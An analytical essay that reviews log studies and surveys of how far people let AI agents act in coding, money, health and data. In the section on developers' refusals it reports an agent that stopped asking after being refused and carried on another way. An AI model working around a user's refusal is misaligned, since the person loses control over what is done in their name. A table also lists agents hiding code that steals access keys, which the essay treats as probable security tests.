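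Mistakes in programming are also unusually easy to catch and undo. Developers can test code before they release it, and version control, which stores earlier states of a project, lets them reverse most edits. A delegation habit that wastes an hour of a programmer's time could do far more harm if someone used it with a bank account.

### What Anthropic's logs record

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on two sets of logs from the company's Claude models. The first came from Claude Code, its coding agent, and let researchers follow whole sessions. The second was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made by agents that Anthropic's customers had built on Claude. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a command or sending a message. Nearly half of the calls involved software engineering.

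The researchers used a Claude model to score each tool call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and to classify whether a human was involved and whether the action could be undone. For privacy reasons, they did not read the logs themselves. They then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged the scores within each cluster.

In Claude Code, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of them, while people who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with about 10 sessions to around 9% among experienced users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that people shift from checking each action beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when it needs correcting.

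Some of this change may have simpler causes. Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, so some newcomers may have wanted auto-approve all along but taken a while to turn it on. The auto-approve data also cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and the study appeared five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have been more willing to delegate from the start.

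Of the tool calls made by customer-built agents, 73% appeared to involve a human in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. The shares for human involvement are upper limits, because the model sometimes labeled calls as involving a human when they did not.

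A complex task gives an agent more chances to go wrong, which is a reason to supervise it more. But approving every step takes longer when there are hundreds, so a person could sensibly approve a smaller share of them. A more complex task also doesn't always have higher stakes. A mistake in a one-line edit to a payment system can be expensive, while a faulty compiler on a hobbyist's laptop harms nobody.

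### Why low average risk proves little

Few clusters combined high risk with high autonomy. The table gives some of those that scored highest on one or the other.

| What the agents were doing | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding code that steals access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Putting fixes into live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
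| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

Anthropic believes many of the riskiest clusters, including attempts to steal data, were security tests. It also couldn't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades were real, which may be why they scored lower for risk than displaying a medical record.

The near absence of risky, highly autonomous work is reassuring about how much harm these agents could have done. But it is weak evidence that people weighed the risks, because most of the work was safe to begin with. If 1% of actions were dangerous and people tossed a coin to decide which actions to supervise, regardless of risk, only 0.5% of all actions would be both dangerous and unsupervised.

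A better test would follow one person across safe and dangerous actions to see whether they supervised the dangerous ones more closely. Anthropic couldn't do this with its customers' agents because it had no reliable way to link separate tool calls into sessions. The cluster averages also combine different users. For example, the cluster for live web applications could include one team that approves every release and another that approves none. In many cases, the company that built the agent may have set its limits, so the logs may not reflect the user's choice.

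Rare actions can also account for most of the expected loss. If errors were equally likely in every action but caused 200 times as much loss when an action was irreversible, the 0.8% of actions that appeared irreversible would account for about 62% of the expected loss, while barely affecting the average risk score.

### Bigger tasks and more experienced users

Users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, have been giving it larger tasks. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied OpenAI's logs and used a model to estimate how long an experienced person would need for each task. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task of an hour or more in a month rose from 35.4% to 70.2%. For tasks of eight hours or more, the share rose from 2.1% to 25.6%.

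Heavier use could explain part of this growth, because the figures count anyone who set at least one such task. If 1% of requests are that long, someone who sends 10 requests in a month has about a 10% chance of sending one, and someone who sends 30 has about a 26% chance. The models also improved over these months, so a longer task did not necessarily carry a higher chance of error. A task's length also does not indicate its stakes, since eight hours of work could produce a game for friends or a new payroll system.

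Johnston and colleagues also measured how many tasks people ran at once. In one week of June 2026, about two thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran two at the same time, while 28.6% of users inside the company ran five or more at some point. Running several agents divides a person's attention, and earlier research found complacency when attention was divided. The logs don't record whether these employees missed more errors.

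Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) provides better evidence about the chance of failure. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model rated how expert each person seemed at the task. An accountant who knew exactly which rules a program had to enforce could count as an expert without knowing how to code.

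Each prompt led to about five agent actions in a typical novice session and 12 in a typical expert session. Novices reached "verified success" in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people rated intermediate or higher. Verified success means that the model classified the session as successful and found firm evidence, such as passing tests. The people whose prompts led to the most actions were therefore also less likely to fail, as we would expect if people delegate more when p is low.

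However, much of the difference in actions came from other factors. After adjustment for the kind of work, its value, the user's occupation, the month and the Claude model, each step up the five-point expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions, or about 41% more over all four steps. The raw gap, from five actions to 12, was far larger. Experts also may not have chosen to give the agent more freedom. The model rated people as more expert partly because they gave precise directions, and precise directions can keep an agent working for longer.

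The study estimated what each task would cost on a freelance marketplace, but it did not measure stakes. The price is a better guide to the benefit of getting the work done than to the damage from a mistake, because a script that costs little to commission can delete a valuable database.

Logs can also make supervision appear to drop sharply on long tasks. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses data from companies' Claude Code sessions, reports low supervision in 83% of the longest turns and 9% of ordinary short ones, where low supervision means that the person was active for no more than 30% of the turn. But two minutes of supervision is 67% of a three-minute turn and only 2% of a 94-minute turn. Long turns can also consist largely of waiting. One agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated test and release process to finish.

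### How often people approve

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. If 97 of every 100 proposed actions are harmless, a perfectly attentive person will approve 97, and so will someone who refuses three at random. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know which actions people refused and how dangerous those actions were.

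The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, so they were willing to refuse. Plans may deserve more scrutiny than single commands, most of which are routine. A plan involves many choices that the user might dislike, and rejecting a bad one can save an hour of work. The gap between the two rejection rates is consistent with people responding to the chance of an error. But a single command can also do the most damage, and approving commands out of habit would produce the same gap.

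People's settings are harder to reconcile with expected loss. By summer 2026, 62% of users had bypassed permission prompts or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed. In June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is almost the same in practice.

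Someone trying to limit expected loss would usually write narrower rules, such as one that lets the agent run tests but not delete folders. A rule that allows any Python program also allows one that deletes a folder. Some of these users may have worked on isolated machines where little could go wrong, and others may not have realised how much their rule allowed.

These rules also make the rise from 93% to 97% more puzzling. If people use the rules to remove routine prompts, the prompts that remain should be riskier on average, and people should refuse a larger share of them. Better agents could have had the opposite effect by proposing fewer bad actions. Anthropic may also have counted approvals differently in the two articles.

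Anthropic published the 97% figure when it announced that auto mode, in which a second model, rather than the user, reviews actions, would become the default on many plans from August 14, 2026. A high approval rate supports the argument for that change. Logs from after that date will be weaker evidence of people's preferences, because many people keep the default setting.

### What developers say they refuse

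*Let the Agent Do It?* studied why people approve or refuse an agent's requests by interviewing 18 software practitioners and then surveying 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

| What practitioners said | Share |
|---|---|
| More likely to grant read-only access | 98.1% |
| More likely to grant access in an isolated environment | 82.2% |
| Check requests to write, delete or gain privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
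| Would never grant access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Would never grant root access (full control of the computer) | 56.1% |
| Read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Would never let an agent delete files | 23.4% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

Most of these preferences follow expected loss. People are stricter about actions that can do more damage, and less strict when an isolated environment limits the damage. They also consider whether an action can be undone. One interviewee who was wary of deletion relied on backups and version control to recover from mistakes.

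However, fewer than half said they read permission requests carefully, and someone who firmly refuses to give an agent root access can still grant it by not noticing that a prompt asks for it. Some of the decline in care over time may be reasonable, since 31.8% said they oversee an agent less after it has performed reliably, but some comes from the habit of clicking through familiar prompts.

Refusing an agent's request doesn't always prevent the outcome the person was worried about. One interviewee refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and continued in another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach complied with the refusals. If it didn't, refusing reduced the expected loss by less than it seemed to.

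### Careful with code, less careful with actions

The most detailed survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), asked 203 users of coding agents about both the code they accept and the actions they approve. The researchers ran it in August and September 2026, recruiting volunteers through social media, referrals and the survey platform Prolific. They kept about a third of the 583 submissions after screening out duplicates, bots and people who answered too fast. The sample may not represent developers in general.

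Developers reported how often they approved seven types of agent actions without close review. The share who often did so was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for using the internet or outside services (36%). Most developers (64%) often approved at least one type without close review.

| Group | Often approved at least one type without close review |
|---|---|
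| Carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code | 61% |
| Reviewed less of the code carefully | 67% |
| Knew of a security or privacy incident or concerning practice | 70% |
| Reported no such incident or practice | 43% |

The difference between the first two groups could be due to chance, but the margin of error was wide enough that a moderate real difference is also possible. Still, most people who took care over code were often casual about some of the actions that produced it. Those actions can do harm that never appears in the code, such as exposing a password.

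The habit of approving actions without close review seems to be concentrated in certain developers. Of the seven types of action, even the one with the lowest rate was often approved this way by 21% of developers. If developers' answers for the seven types were independent, at least 81% would often do this for at least one type, but only 64% did. Developers who are casual about one type of action must therefore tend to be casual about others.

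Some developers paid more attention where more was at stake. People who inspected diffs, which show exactly what an agent has changed in the code, were less likely to let an agent read secrets, access personal or confidential data, change live systems or run destructive commands. Wu, Wermke and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, although naturally careful people may also be more likely to read diffs.

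The result for people who knew of incidents is harder to explain. Knowing that agents can leak secrets should raise a person's estimate of p and so make them more careful. Heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, but the association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Careless approval might itself lead to incidents that people then remember. The researchers collected all the answers at one time, so the survey can't show whether the careless approval or the incidents came first.

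Between 62% and 68% of developers were very or extremely concerned about each of several dangers, including leaked secrets and unsafe commands. More concerned developers were more likely to take some privacy precautions, such as removing sensitive details from prompts, but were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access.

The 65 developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven action types. This is the clearest conflict with expected loss. Some may have had other protections, such as a separate test system, that made a quick approval less dangerous. They may also have received more approval prompts, and so had more occasions to approve one quickly. But if higher stakes had made them more careful with approvals, they should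 have reported approving without close review less often than other developers.

Developers seemed to weigh effort more consistently. When they chose to work without an agent, 59% did so because doing the task themselves would be faster or easier, and 38% because guiding and correcting the agent would take more work. Half also said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. In terms of the formula, c clearly affects their choices and sometimes outweighs p and S.

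When the researchers asked developers what would make them grant agents more autonomy, the answers covered every part of expected loss. Of 175 responses, 66% mentioned reliability, which lowers p. About a third asked to see what the agent was doing, which would raise d, and a similar share wanted limits on what it could do. In 19% of responses, developers wanted to be able to limit or undo the damage from mistakes. So, like the people in the Consumer Reports survey, developers recognise what would make delegation safer, even if they don't always act on it.

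### Who grants autonomy

If people matched autonomy to risk, they would give agents more autonomy in some activities than in others. Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked developers to rate the autonomy they gave agents in each of 11 activities, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). For testing, 53% of developers gave a 4 or 5, compared with 51% for documentation, 39% for security and compliance, and 34% for planning. It makes sense to supervise agents more closely on security than on documentation.

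But these differences were small compared with those between developers. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variance in the ratings, and differences between activities explained 2.1%. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, was therefore about 3.6 times as large between developers as between activities. Who is using the agent predicts its autonomy much better than the kind of work it is doing.

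An earlier study by Choudhuri and colleagues found that 448 Microsoft developers would accept less AI autonomy where they were responsible for the outcome. Wu, Wermke and colleagues suggest that habit and convenience may matter more when people grant autonomy in practice than when they say what they would accept. Many agents also apply one permission setting to a whole session or project, which makes it inconvenient to change the limits for each activity.

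The 2.1% doesn't measure the effect of stakes, however. "Testing" could mean checking a hobby website or a system that controls a medical device. Developers could grant the right amount of autonomy in each case, and the average for testing wouldn't show that they had adjusted for the stakes.

The remaining 70.3% of the variance could include many choices that track expected loss. Suppose one developer supervises testing closely because the tests run on live customer data, but lets the agent write documentation alone. Another does the reverse, because the tests are harmless and the documentation tells nurses how to use a device. Both are tracking expected loss, but the two developers have the same average level of supervision, and so do the two activities, so all of the variation is counted as unexplained.

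The unexplained variation in ratings also includes random differences in how people use a five-point scale. Each developer rated each activity only once, so the analysis can't separate a real preference for supervising a particular activity from an answer that would have been different the next day. Asking developers to repeat their ratings would show how much of the variation was noise. Asking them how likely an error was in each activity, and how much harm it would do, would show whether the rest followed expected loss.

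The survey's evidence on approvals doesn't support the idea that developers with more to lose are generally more careful. Differences between developers could still be sensible, since some work on riskier projects or are better at catching errors.

### Active monitoring or less care

Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, which would mean that experienced users replace approval with another form of oversight. Wu, Wermke and colleagues found no sign that developers who grant more autonomy compensate with closer review or more safeguards. Higher autonomy was associated with more approval without close review in 48 of the 77 combinations of activity and action type they tested, and with greater use of safeguards in none of 110 combinations.

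Both findings could be correct, because interrupting an agent and reading its prompts are different kinds of oversight. Someone who watches the agent work may see less need to study each request. In the survey, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The researchers did not test whether the people who watched closely were also the ones who approved actions quickly.

Anthropic's published trends don't establish this either, because they are averages for everyone at a given level of experience. Suppose the shift to auto-approve caused the whole rise in interruptions, and sessions were equally long. For interruptions to rise from 5% to 9% of turns as auto-approve rose from 20% to 40% of sessions, people would have had to interrupt 21% of turns on auto-approve and only 1% of the others. The gap may be that large. If it is smaller, something else also contributed,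 such as harder tasks, which Anthropic mentions as a possible cause.

Independent logs offer little evidence that people watch more closely when they delegate more. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish them. Claude Code users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, and the rate was stable over time. They also objected to or corrected the agent's work after about 46% of prompts, whether they wrote much of the code themselves or left nearly all of it to the agent.

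Code written almost entirely by agents introduced 0.47 security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when people and agents wrote it together. People who delegated nearly everything therefore had more flaws to catch, but didn't push back more often. Some may have been building experiments in which a security flaw hardly mattered. The counts also come from an automated scanner, which can't measure how much harm each weakness would do.

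In Anthropic's February study, the most common reason for interrupting an agent was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the five most common reasons was to stop something dangerous. In the survey, 65% of developers said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Dangerous commands may be rarer than other problems, so these figures don't show that people ignore them.

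Monitoring works well for mistakes that develop slowly. A person who sees an agent choose a poor design can stop it and restore the earlier code. But a deletion can finish before they have read the command, and interrupting the agent afterwards won't bring back files that have no backup. The interruptions that Anthropic counted may therefore catch many frequent, minor errors while doing little about rare, serious ones. Approval beforehand or a firm limit on access would do more to reduce the expected loss from serious errors.

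Logs of corrections also miss errors that nobody noticed. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used developers' objections to identify failures in 20,574 coding sessions. A developer who accepts a hidden defect, as most did in the experiment with silent defects, raises no objection, so the session would look like a success and the lack of an interruption would look like justified trust.

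The survey has a different limitation, because it relies on people's memory of their own attention. Someone who uses auto-approve sees few prompts and may struggle to say how closely they review them. Approving a familiar command "without close review" can also be sensible. Claude Code's logs could provide a stronger test, because they link actions within a session. Researchers could compare how long the same person takes over prompts for harmless edits and for irreversible deletions, and check whether that person switches off auto-approve before working on a live system.

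## Money, health and confidential data: what people do

Outside programming, most of the evidence on what people let AI do comes from self-reports. These often group together asking a chatbot for advice, such as which savings account pays more, and letting an agent act, such as by moving the money.

### Money

EY, a consultancy that advises companies on AI, surveyed 18,152 people in 23 markets for *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* (2026). In the previous six months, 16% had used AI that acted on their behalf without human intervention. Ten percent had used agents to buy products, and 11% had used AI to refill shopping carts and make purchases. Eleven percent said that AI managed their finances and carried out banking tasks, and 9% had used a self-driving vehicle or taxi.

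These shares are surprisingly high, given that only 1% of US adults in the Consumer Reports survey had ever used an agent for financial tasks without approving each action. Use may be higher in some of EY's other markets, especially since its samples in China, India, Brazil and Japan represent only people who are online. But EY's respondents may also have counted standing orders and subscriptions. The answers about self-driving vehicles suggest that some people read the questions loosely. Driverless taxis run in only a few cities, so many of the 9% were probably thinking of driver assistance.

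The four shares add up to 41%, but only 16% of people had used such AI at all. If the 16% covers the same four uses, those people had tried between two and three of them on average. Either a small group delegates many different things, or it just answers yes to most questions.

EY also asked people how they would prefer AI to be involved in various situations. Four of these involved money or purchases.

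| Situation | AI acts alone | AI assists | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redeeming loyalty offers or discounts | 36% | 45% | 18% |
| Resolving customer service or billing issues | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| Shopping online for household items | 19% | 46% | 36% |
| Making investment decisions | 14% | 53% | 33% |

Slightly more people rejected AI for household shopping than for investments. Among those who would use AI, however, 29% wanted it to shop alone and only 21% wanted it to invest alone. For discounts, where a mistake can cost very little, 44% wanted it to act alone. This pattern fits the idea that delegation tracks expected loss, since people kept more control when the stakes were higher but still used the agent. The four situations also differ in how much effort AI saves and how enjoyable the task is, so stakes may not explain the pattern.

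*The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) examined what people asked a browser agent to do in practice. The agent is built into Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, where most of the researchers worked. It can click through websites and act in connected applications. The researchers used automatic classifiers to label every agent request from a random sample of 100,000 users between July and October 2025. The table's last two columns give shares of the requests on each subject, and one request could include both searching and buying.

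| Subject | Share of all requests | Search | Buy, book or trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods | 8.9% | 71.9% | 5% or less |
| Flights and transport | 2.7% | 93.4% | 9.5% |
| Investments and banking | 2.3% | 28.8% | 7.8% |
| Lodging | 1.8% | 92.9% | 5.5% |
| Services | 1.0% | 54.5% | 20.2% |
| Restaurants | 0.4% | 73.8% | 25.0% |

Together, these requests to buy, book or trade made up at most about 1.3% of what people asked the agent to do. Buying or selling stocks accounted for 0.18%. Early users of an agent browser are likely to be enthusiasts, but even they mostly used it to find and compare things.

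The last column only partly tracks stakes. People asked for a restaurant booking, which usually costs nothing to cancel, more readily than for a flight or a trade. But they rarely asked the agent to complete a purchase of goods, although many goods are cheap and returnable. The little time they would save by delegating that step may explain this better than the stakes do. In 19.8% of requests about goods, people asked the agent to add products to the cart, which leaves only the payment. Checking the cart and clicking "buy" takes seconds, and the person may catch a wrong size or quantity.

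A low rate of purchases doesn't prove that people are reluctant to let agents buy things, since people who shop without an agent also look at far more things than they buy. The labels matched reference labels for 81% of tasks, so a few mislabelled searches could noticeably change a category as small as stock trades. The labels also describe what the user wanted, so they don't show whether the agent completed the purchase.

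AI can also influence spending when people approve the final purchase themselves. PYMNTS's *AI Takes the First Step in Shopping* (2026) reports that people who followed AI to a new retailer spent considerably more on AI-assisted purchases than the average person who used AI to research shopping. They may already have been bigger spenders. But someone who buys whatever the AI recommends is still letting it make most of the decision.

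Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, classified 177,436 public tools that developers built for agents to use through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. He rated each tool's stakes by the occupation it supports, using a US survey of how much workers' decisions affect other people and their employer's reputation and finances. Most tools that let agents act supported medium-stakes occupations. Finance was the exception, with far more such tools than expected for its high stakes, given the pattern across occupations.

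The pattern was weak, as stakes explained only about 3% of the variation in the number of tools per occupation. Rating whole occupations also hides differences between tasks, since a tool that fetches a share price and one that sells the shares can both belong to a high-stakes occupation.

The number of servers (packages of tools) that could make payments rose about 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The number of public tools of all kinds rose 36-fold over the same period, so the increase in payment servers seems to reflect general growth rather than a rush towards letting agents spend money.

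Downloads suggest that demand for these tools lags behind supply. In Stein's data, business management, finance and customer service made up 18% of the tools but only 4% of downloads. A download is weak evidence of use, because a developer may install a tool to try it once, and the data exclude tools that people reach through a company's own service. An agent that controls a browser can also pay at an ordinary checkout without a payment tool.

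### Health

Health is the area where people ask AI for advice most. OpenAI says that 40 million people use ChatGPT for healthcare every day, and that 200 million of its 800 million weekly users ask at least one health question each week (TechRadar, *OpenAI says 40 million people use ChatGPT for healthcare every day*). A correction to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) clarifies that the 40 million figure is worldwide.

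An OpenAI survey, described in Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says*, found that three in five US adults had used AI for their health in the past three months. Independent polls found much lower figures. The health research organisation KFF (2026) interviewed 1,343 US adults in February and March and found that 32% had used AI for health information in the past year. A Gallup survey of 5,660 adults from late 2025, reported in West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026), found that one in four had done so. OpenAI has an interest in reporting a high figure, and its question covered "health or healthcare", which could include planning meals or reading an insurance letter.

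In most of this use, the AI only gives information, so people are not delegating to an agent, though the information can still change what they do. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 51% of US adults use chatbots. Half of those users ask what is causing their symptoms, 39% ask for help with lab results and 29% ask for help deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider. The last group is about 15% of all adults, close to the 16% that KFF found for the past year.

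The AI's answer to that question can lead a person to skip the check that would have caught its mistake. A doctor's examination raises d, the share of errors caught in time. If the AI wrongly says a symptom is harmless and the person stays home, d depends on whether the symptom gets noticeably worse.

KFF found that 58% of people who used AI for physical health later followed up with a doctor, compared with 42% of those who used it for mental health. The others didn't necessarily skip care they needed, since a question about vitamins may not call for an appointment. Gallup asked about skipped visits more directly, and 14% of people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days said that what it told them led them not to see a provider they otherwise would have seen.

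West Health estimates that this represents roughly 14 million Americans, but its other figures imply at most about 9 million. The 14% applies only to recent users, who are part of the 66 million adults who have used AI for health. The 14% also relies on people knowing what they would have done without the AI.

Skipping a visit can be sensible. If, to use invented figures, a visit costs $200 in fees and lost time and a missed illness would do $20,000 worth of harm, staying home has the lower expected cost when the chance that the AI has missed something a doctor would catch is below 1%. If the visit costs only $30, that chance has to be below 0.15%. The same advice from the same chatbot can therefore justify different decisions.

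People's reasons suggest that they do consider the money and time it takes to see a doctor. Among recent users in the Gallup survey, 27% turned to AI partly because they didn't want to pay for a doctor's visit and 21% because they had no time to make an appointment. Being unable to pay was a reason for 32% of people earning under $24,000 a year and 2% of those earning $180,000 or more. PBS describes an assistant principal who sometimes works 70 hours a week and asks chatbots whether an ailment is worth taking time off to see a doctor. She does this only for ailments she feels are minor, so she is considering the stakes, but her judgment of what is minor may be least reliable when an ailment is serious.

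None of these polls measured how likely people thought the AI was to be wrong. The West Health poll comes closest. It found that 11% of recent users had received advice they believed was unsafe, but that figure leaves out bad advice they didn't recognise.

There is far less evidence of AI taking action on health. When EY asked about health decisions based on data from wearable devices, 21% preferred AI to act by itself, for example by booking a doctor's appointment. The Comet study had no separate category for health. Stein found public tools for managing medication, but medical tools generally supported smaller tasks, such as processing images, and did not authorise prescriptions.

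People hold firmer views about AI when others use it on them. In the Pew Research Center survey, 80% said that a provider should tell them if AI is explaining their lab results, although 39% of chatbot users themselves ask AI to help explain such results. These answers are compatible because someone who asks a chatbot knows where the explanation came from and can ask a doctor to confirm it, while a patient who doesn't know that AI was involved has no reason to be careful.

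### Confidential data

According to KFF, 41% of adults who consulted AI about their health had uploaded personal medical information, such as test results or doctors' notes. This group makes up 13% of all adults. But 77% of adults said they were very or somewhat concerned about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools.

KFF also reports that 65% of the uploaders were concerned. Combined with the earlier figures, this means that roughly 11% of concerned adults had uploaded medical information, compared with roughly 20% of everyone else. Concerned people were therefore less likely to upload, as we would expect if people take the possible loss into account. It is unclear which causes which, since people who upload a test result and see no harm may worry less afterwards. The 65% also comes from only about 190 people.

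People who are concerned but upload anyway aren't necessarily making a mistake. The loss from a leak depends on the record, and a cholesterol reading is less sensitive than notes from a psychiatrist. Only a quarter of uploaders were "very concerned". The poll didn't cover what people had uploaded or whether they had removed their names.

Pew Research Center asked people who use chatbots for health how comfortable they would be sharing personal health information with one. A quarter were not too or not at all comfortable, 42% were somewhat comfortable, and 29% were very or extremely comfortable. Those who were somewhat comfortable might well share one kind of record and withhold another.

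Personal agents can also find private information in a user's accounts without the user uploading it. In the Comet logs, 11.2% of agent requests took place in email services. Of the requests to manage email, 49.1% were to search or filter messages, 30.6% to delete messages or unsubscribe from them, and 9.6% to send them. Of all agent requests, 2.3% involved registering for an account or logging in to one, and another 2.3% involved completing job applications, which usually contain a person's address and work history.

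People were therefore willing to let the agent use private information and act in their name, even though they seldom asked it to spend money. Requests to complete job applications outnumbered all requests to buy, book or trade combined. One reason may be that delegating an application saves more time, since an application can take an hour and a payment takes a moment. Another may be that financial losses are easier to notice. A wrong payment shows up on a statement, but a person may never find out that an agent disclosed something from their inbox.

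When a worker discloses confidential data, much of the loss falls on the employer, its customers or its patients. A worker who pastes a client's contract into a chatbot may save an hour by putting someone else at risk. Breaking an employer's rule also differs from breaking one's own, because the worker may never have agreed with the employer's rule.

Epoch AI surveyed 1,106 employed US adults in July 2026 for *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026). Among those whose jobs involve the task, 46% used AI for analysing data, 39% for reading work documents and 25% for maintaining records. All three tasks can involve confidential material, so the figures give an idea of how often people have the opportunity to share it with AI. But Epoch AI asked how much of the work AI did, so the answers don't distinguish an employee who summarises a public report on an approved company system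 from one who uploads a customer list to a personal account.

Workers in that survey used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with only minor edits. Like a high approval rate, this figure doesn't show how carefully they checked. It is also a poor measure of how they protect confidential data, because workers disclose a document when they give it to the AI, and editing the output can't undo that.

### When words and behaviour seem to conflict

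The published totals from EY's survey can't establish that people use AI despite saying they don't trust it, although EY presents the survey as evidence of this. In the survey, 36% said they would not use AI to shop for household items, and 11% said that AI already refilled their carts and made purchases. The overlap between these groups could be anywhere from zero, in which case nobody acted against their stated view, to the full 11%, in which case almost a third of the people who reject AI shopping let AI do it.

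Two groups in the same population must overlap only if their shares add up to more than 100%, and then by at least the excess. The shares in surveys of delegation seldom add up to that much, because many people refuse to let AI act and few allow it. If half of a population refuses to let agents spend money and a tenth lets them, it may be that no one is breaking their own rule.

West Health suggests, correctly, that many people make health decisions based on AI without full confidence in its accuracy. Among recent users, 96% did not strongly trust the information, and 14% skipped a visit because of it. These add up to 110%, so at least 10% of recent users must be in both groups. The figures do not show the stronger claim that people skip visits on advice they distrust, because only 34% distrusted the information and the 14% could all be among the 33% who trusted it.

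Comparing countries doesn't solve the problem either. People in EY's "Pioneer Markets" felt more positive about AI than people in its two other groups of markets, and 24% had used AI that acts for them, compared with 13% and 11% in the other groups. But EY picked the pioneers partly for their high use and positive attitudes, so the two were bound to go together. Even if countries with more positive attitudes did use agents more, that wouldn't show that the people with positive attitudes were the ones using them.

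To find out whether people's limits erode, researchers need each person's stated limit, a record of what that person did later, and some idea of what they learned in between. Yan's experiment on standing rules has the first two, but it covered a simulated day with no real money.

The KFF poll links attitudes and behaviour for real medical records, but it asked about both at the same time, and people can be concerned about privacy and still intend to share some information. EY asked the same people about their preferences and behaviour, so it could report how many of those who reject AI shopping had let AI shop for them, but it has published only the separate totals.

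Perplexity's logs follow individuals over time but don't include what those people had said they would allow. Yang and colleagues compared each user's first agent request with all requests. Work, learning and careers made up a larger share of all requests than of first requests, travel and entertainment made up a smaller share, and shopping's share was about the same. This suggests that people did not start with harmless subjects and then move towards shopping. But the data cover less than four months, and shopping's share could stay the same even if people moved from comparing products to buying them.

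A company could run a better test by asking new users what its agent should never do and comparing their answers with the logs some months later. It would also have to ask users who had since let the agent do one of those things whether good experience with it had changed their minds.

### Convenience, defaults and lasting access

If people do drift past their limits, convenience is the best-documented reason. In the KFF poll, 65% of people who used AI for health said a major reason was wanting quick information or support, while only 18% said a major reason was believing it was as reliable as a health care provider. When EY asked what people expect to gain from companies' use of AI, 57% chose faster service and 57% chose lower prices, but only 25% chose having fewer decisions to make. People seem to want to save time and money more than they want to give up control, though they may give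 up control to save time.

Agents can save people a lot of time. In *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026) compared Perplexity's agent, Computer, with its search product on tasks that began with nearly identical requests. They estimate that the agent cut the time to finish a task from 269 minutes to 36. For someone whose time is worth $20 an hour, that saves about $78, which would justify accepting up to that much more in expected loss. People also used more of their follow-up requests to the agent to verify and extend the work, so they spent some of the saved time on checking. The estimate comes largely from Perplexity's own staff, who have an interest in reporting a large saving.

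Convenience leads to bad delegation only when it keeps people from considering the risk. Uploading a blood test to avoid a week of worry may be worth the risk, but someone who uploads a whole medical file because picking out the relevant page is tedious has accepted a much larger possible loss to save a minute.

Defaults can change what an agent does even if its user's views stay the same. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), ChatGPT Agent has approval steps for sensitive operations, while Comet continues on its own once a user starts it. Someone who switches from ChatGPT Agent to Comet gives up those steps, perhaps without noticing, so a log of unapproved actions in Comet is weak evidence that the user chose to go without approval.

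The risk from lasting access is easier to miss, and the evidence for it is less direct. A person who lets a browser agent search their email has usually also let it delete and send messages. If they stay logged in, they don't have to decide about access again for the next task. The original choice may have been sound for a single search, but the possible loss grows as the inbox fills up and the agent takes on more tasks.

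The kinds of tools people install make this more likely. Stein found that general-purpose tools, such as those that control a browser or run any code, rose from 41% to 50% of downloads between November 2024 and February 2026. Of the downloads of general-purpose servers, 94% were of servers that could act. With a browser tool, the possible loss depends on which accounts are open and what the agent does.

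Webster (2026), in *Who Really Wants an AI Personal Assistant?*, writes that consumers hand over control "one key at a time". Granting access gradually would let people learn how often an agent makes mistakes before they trust it with more. But this works only if each permission covers one thing, and a browser agent can use every account its user is logged in to.

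## Incident reports: what delegation has cost

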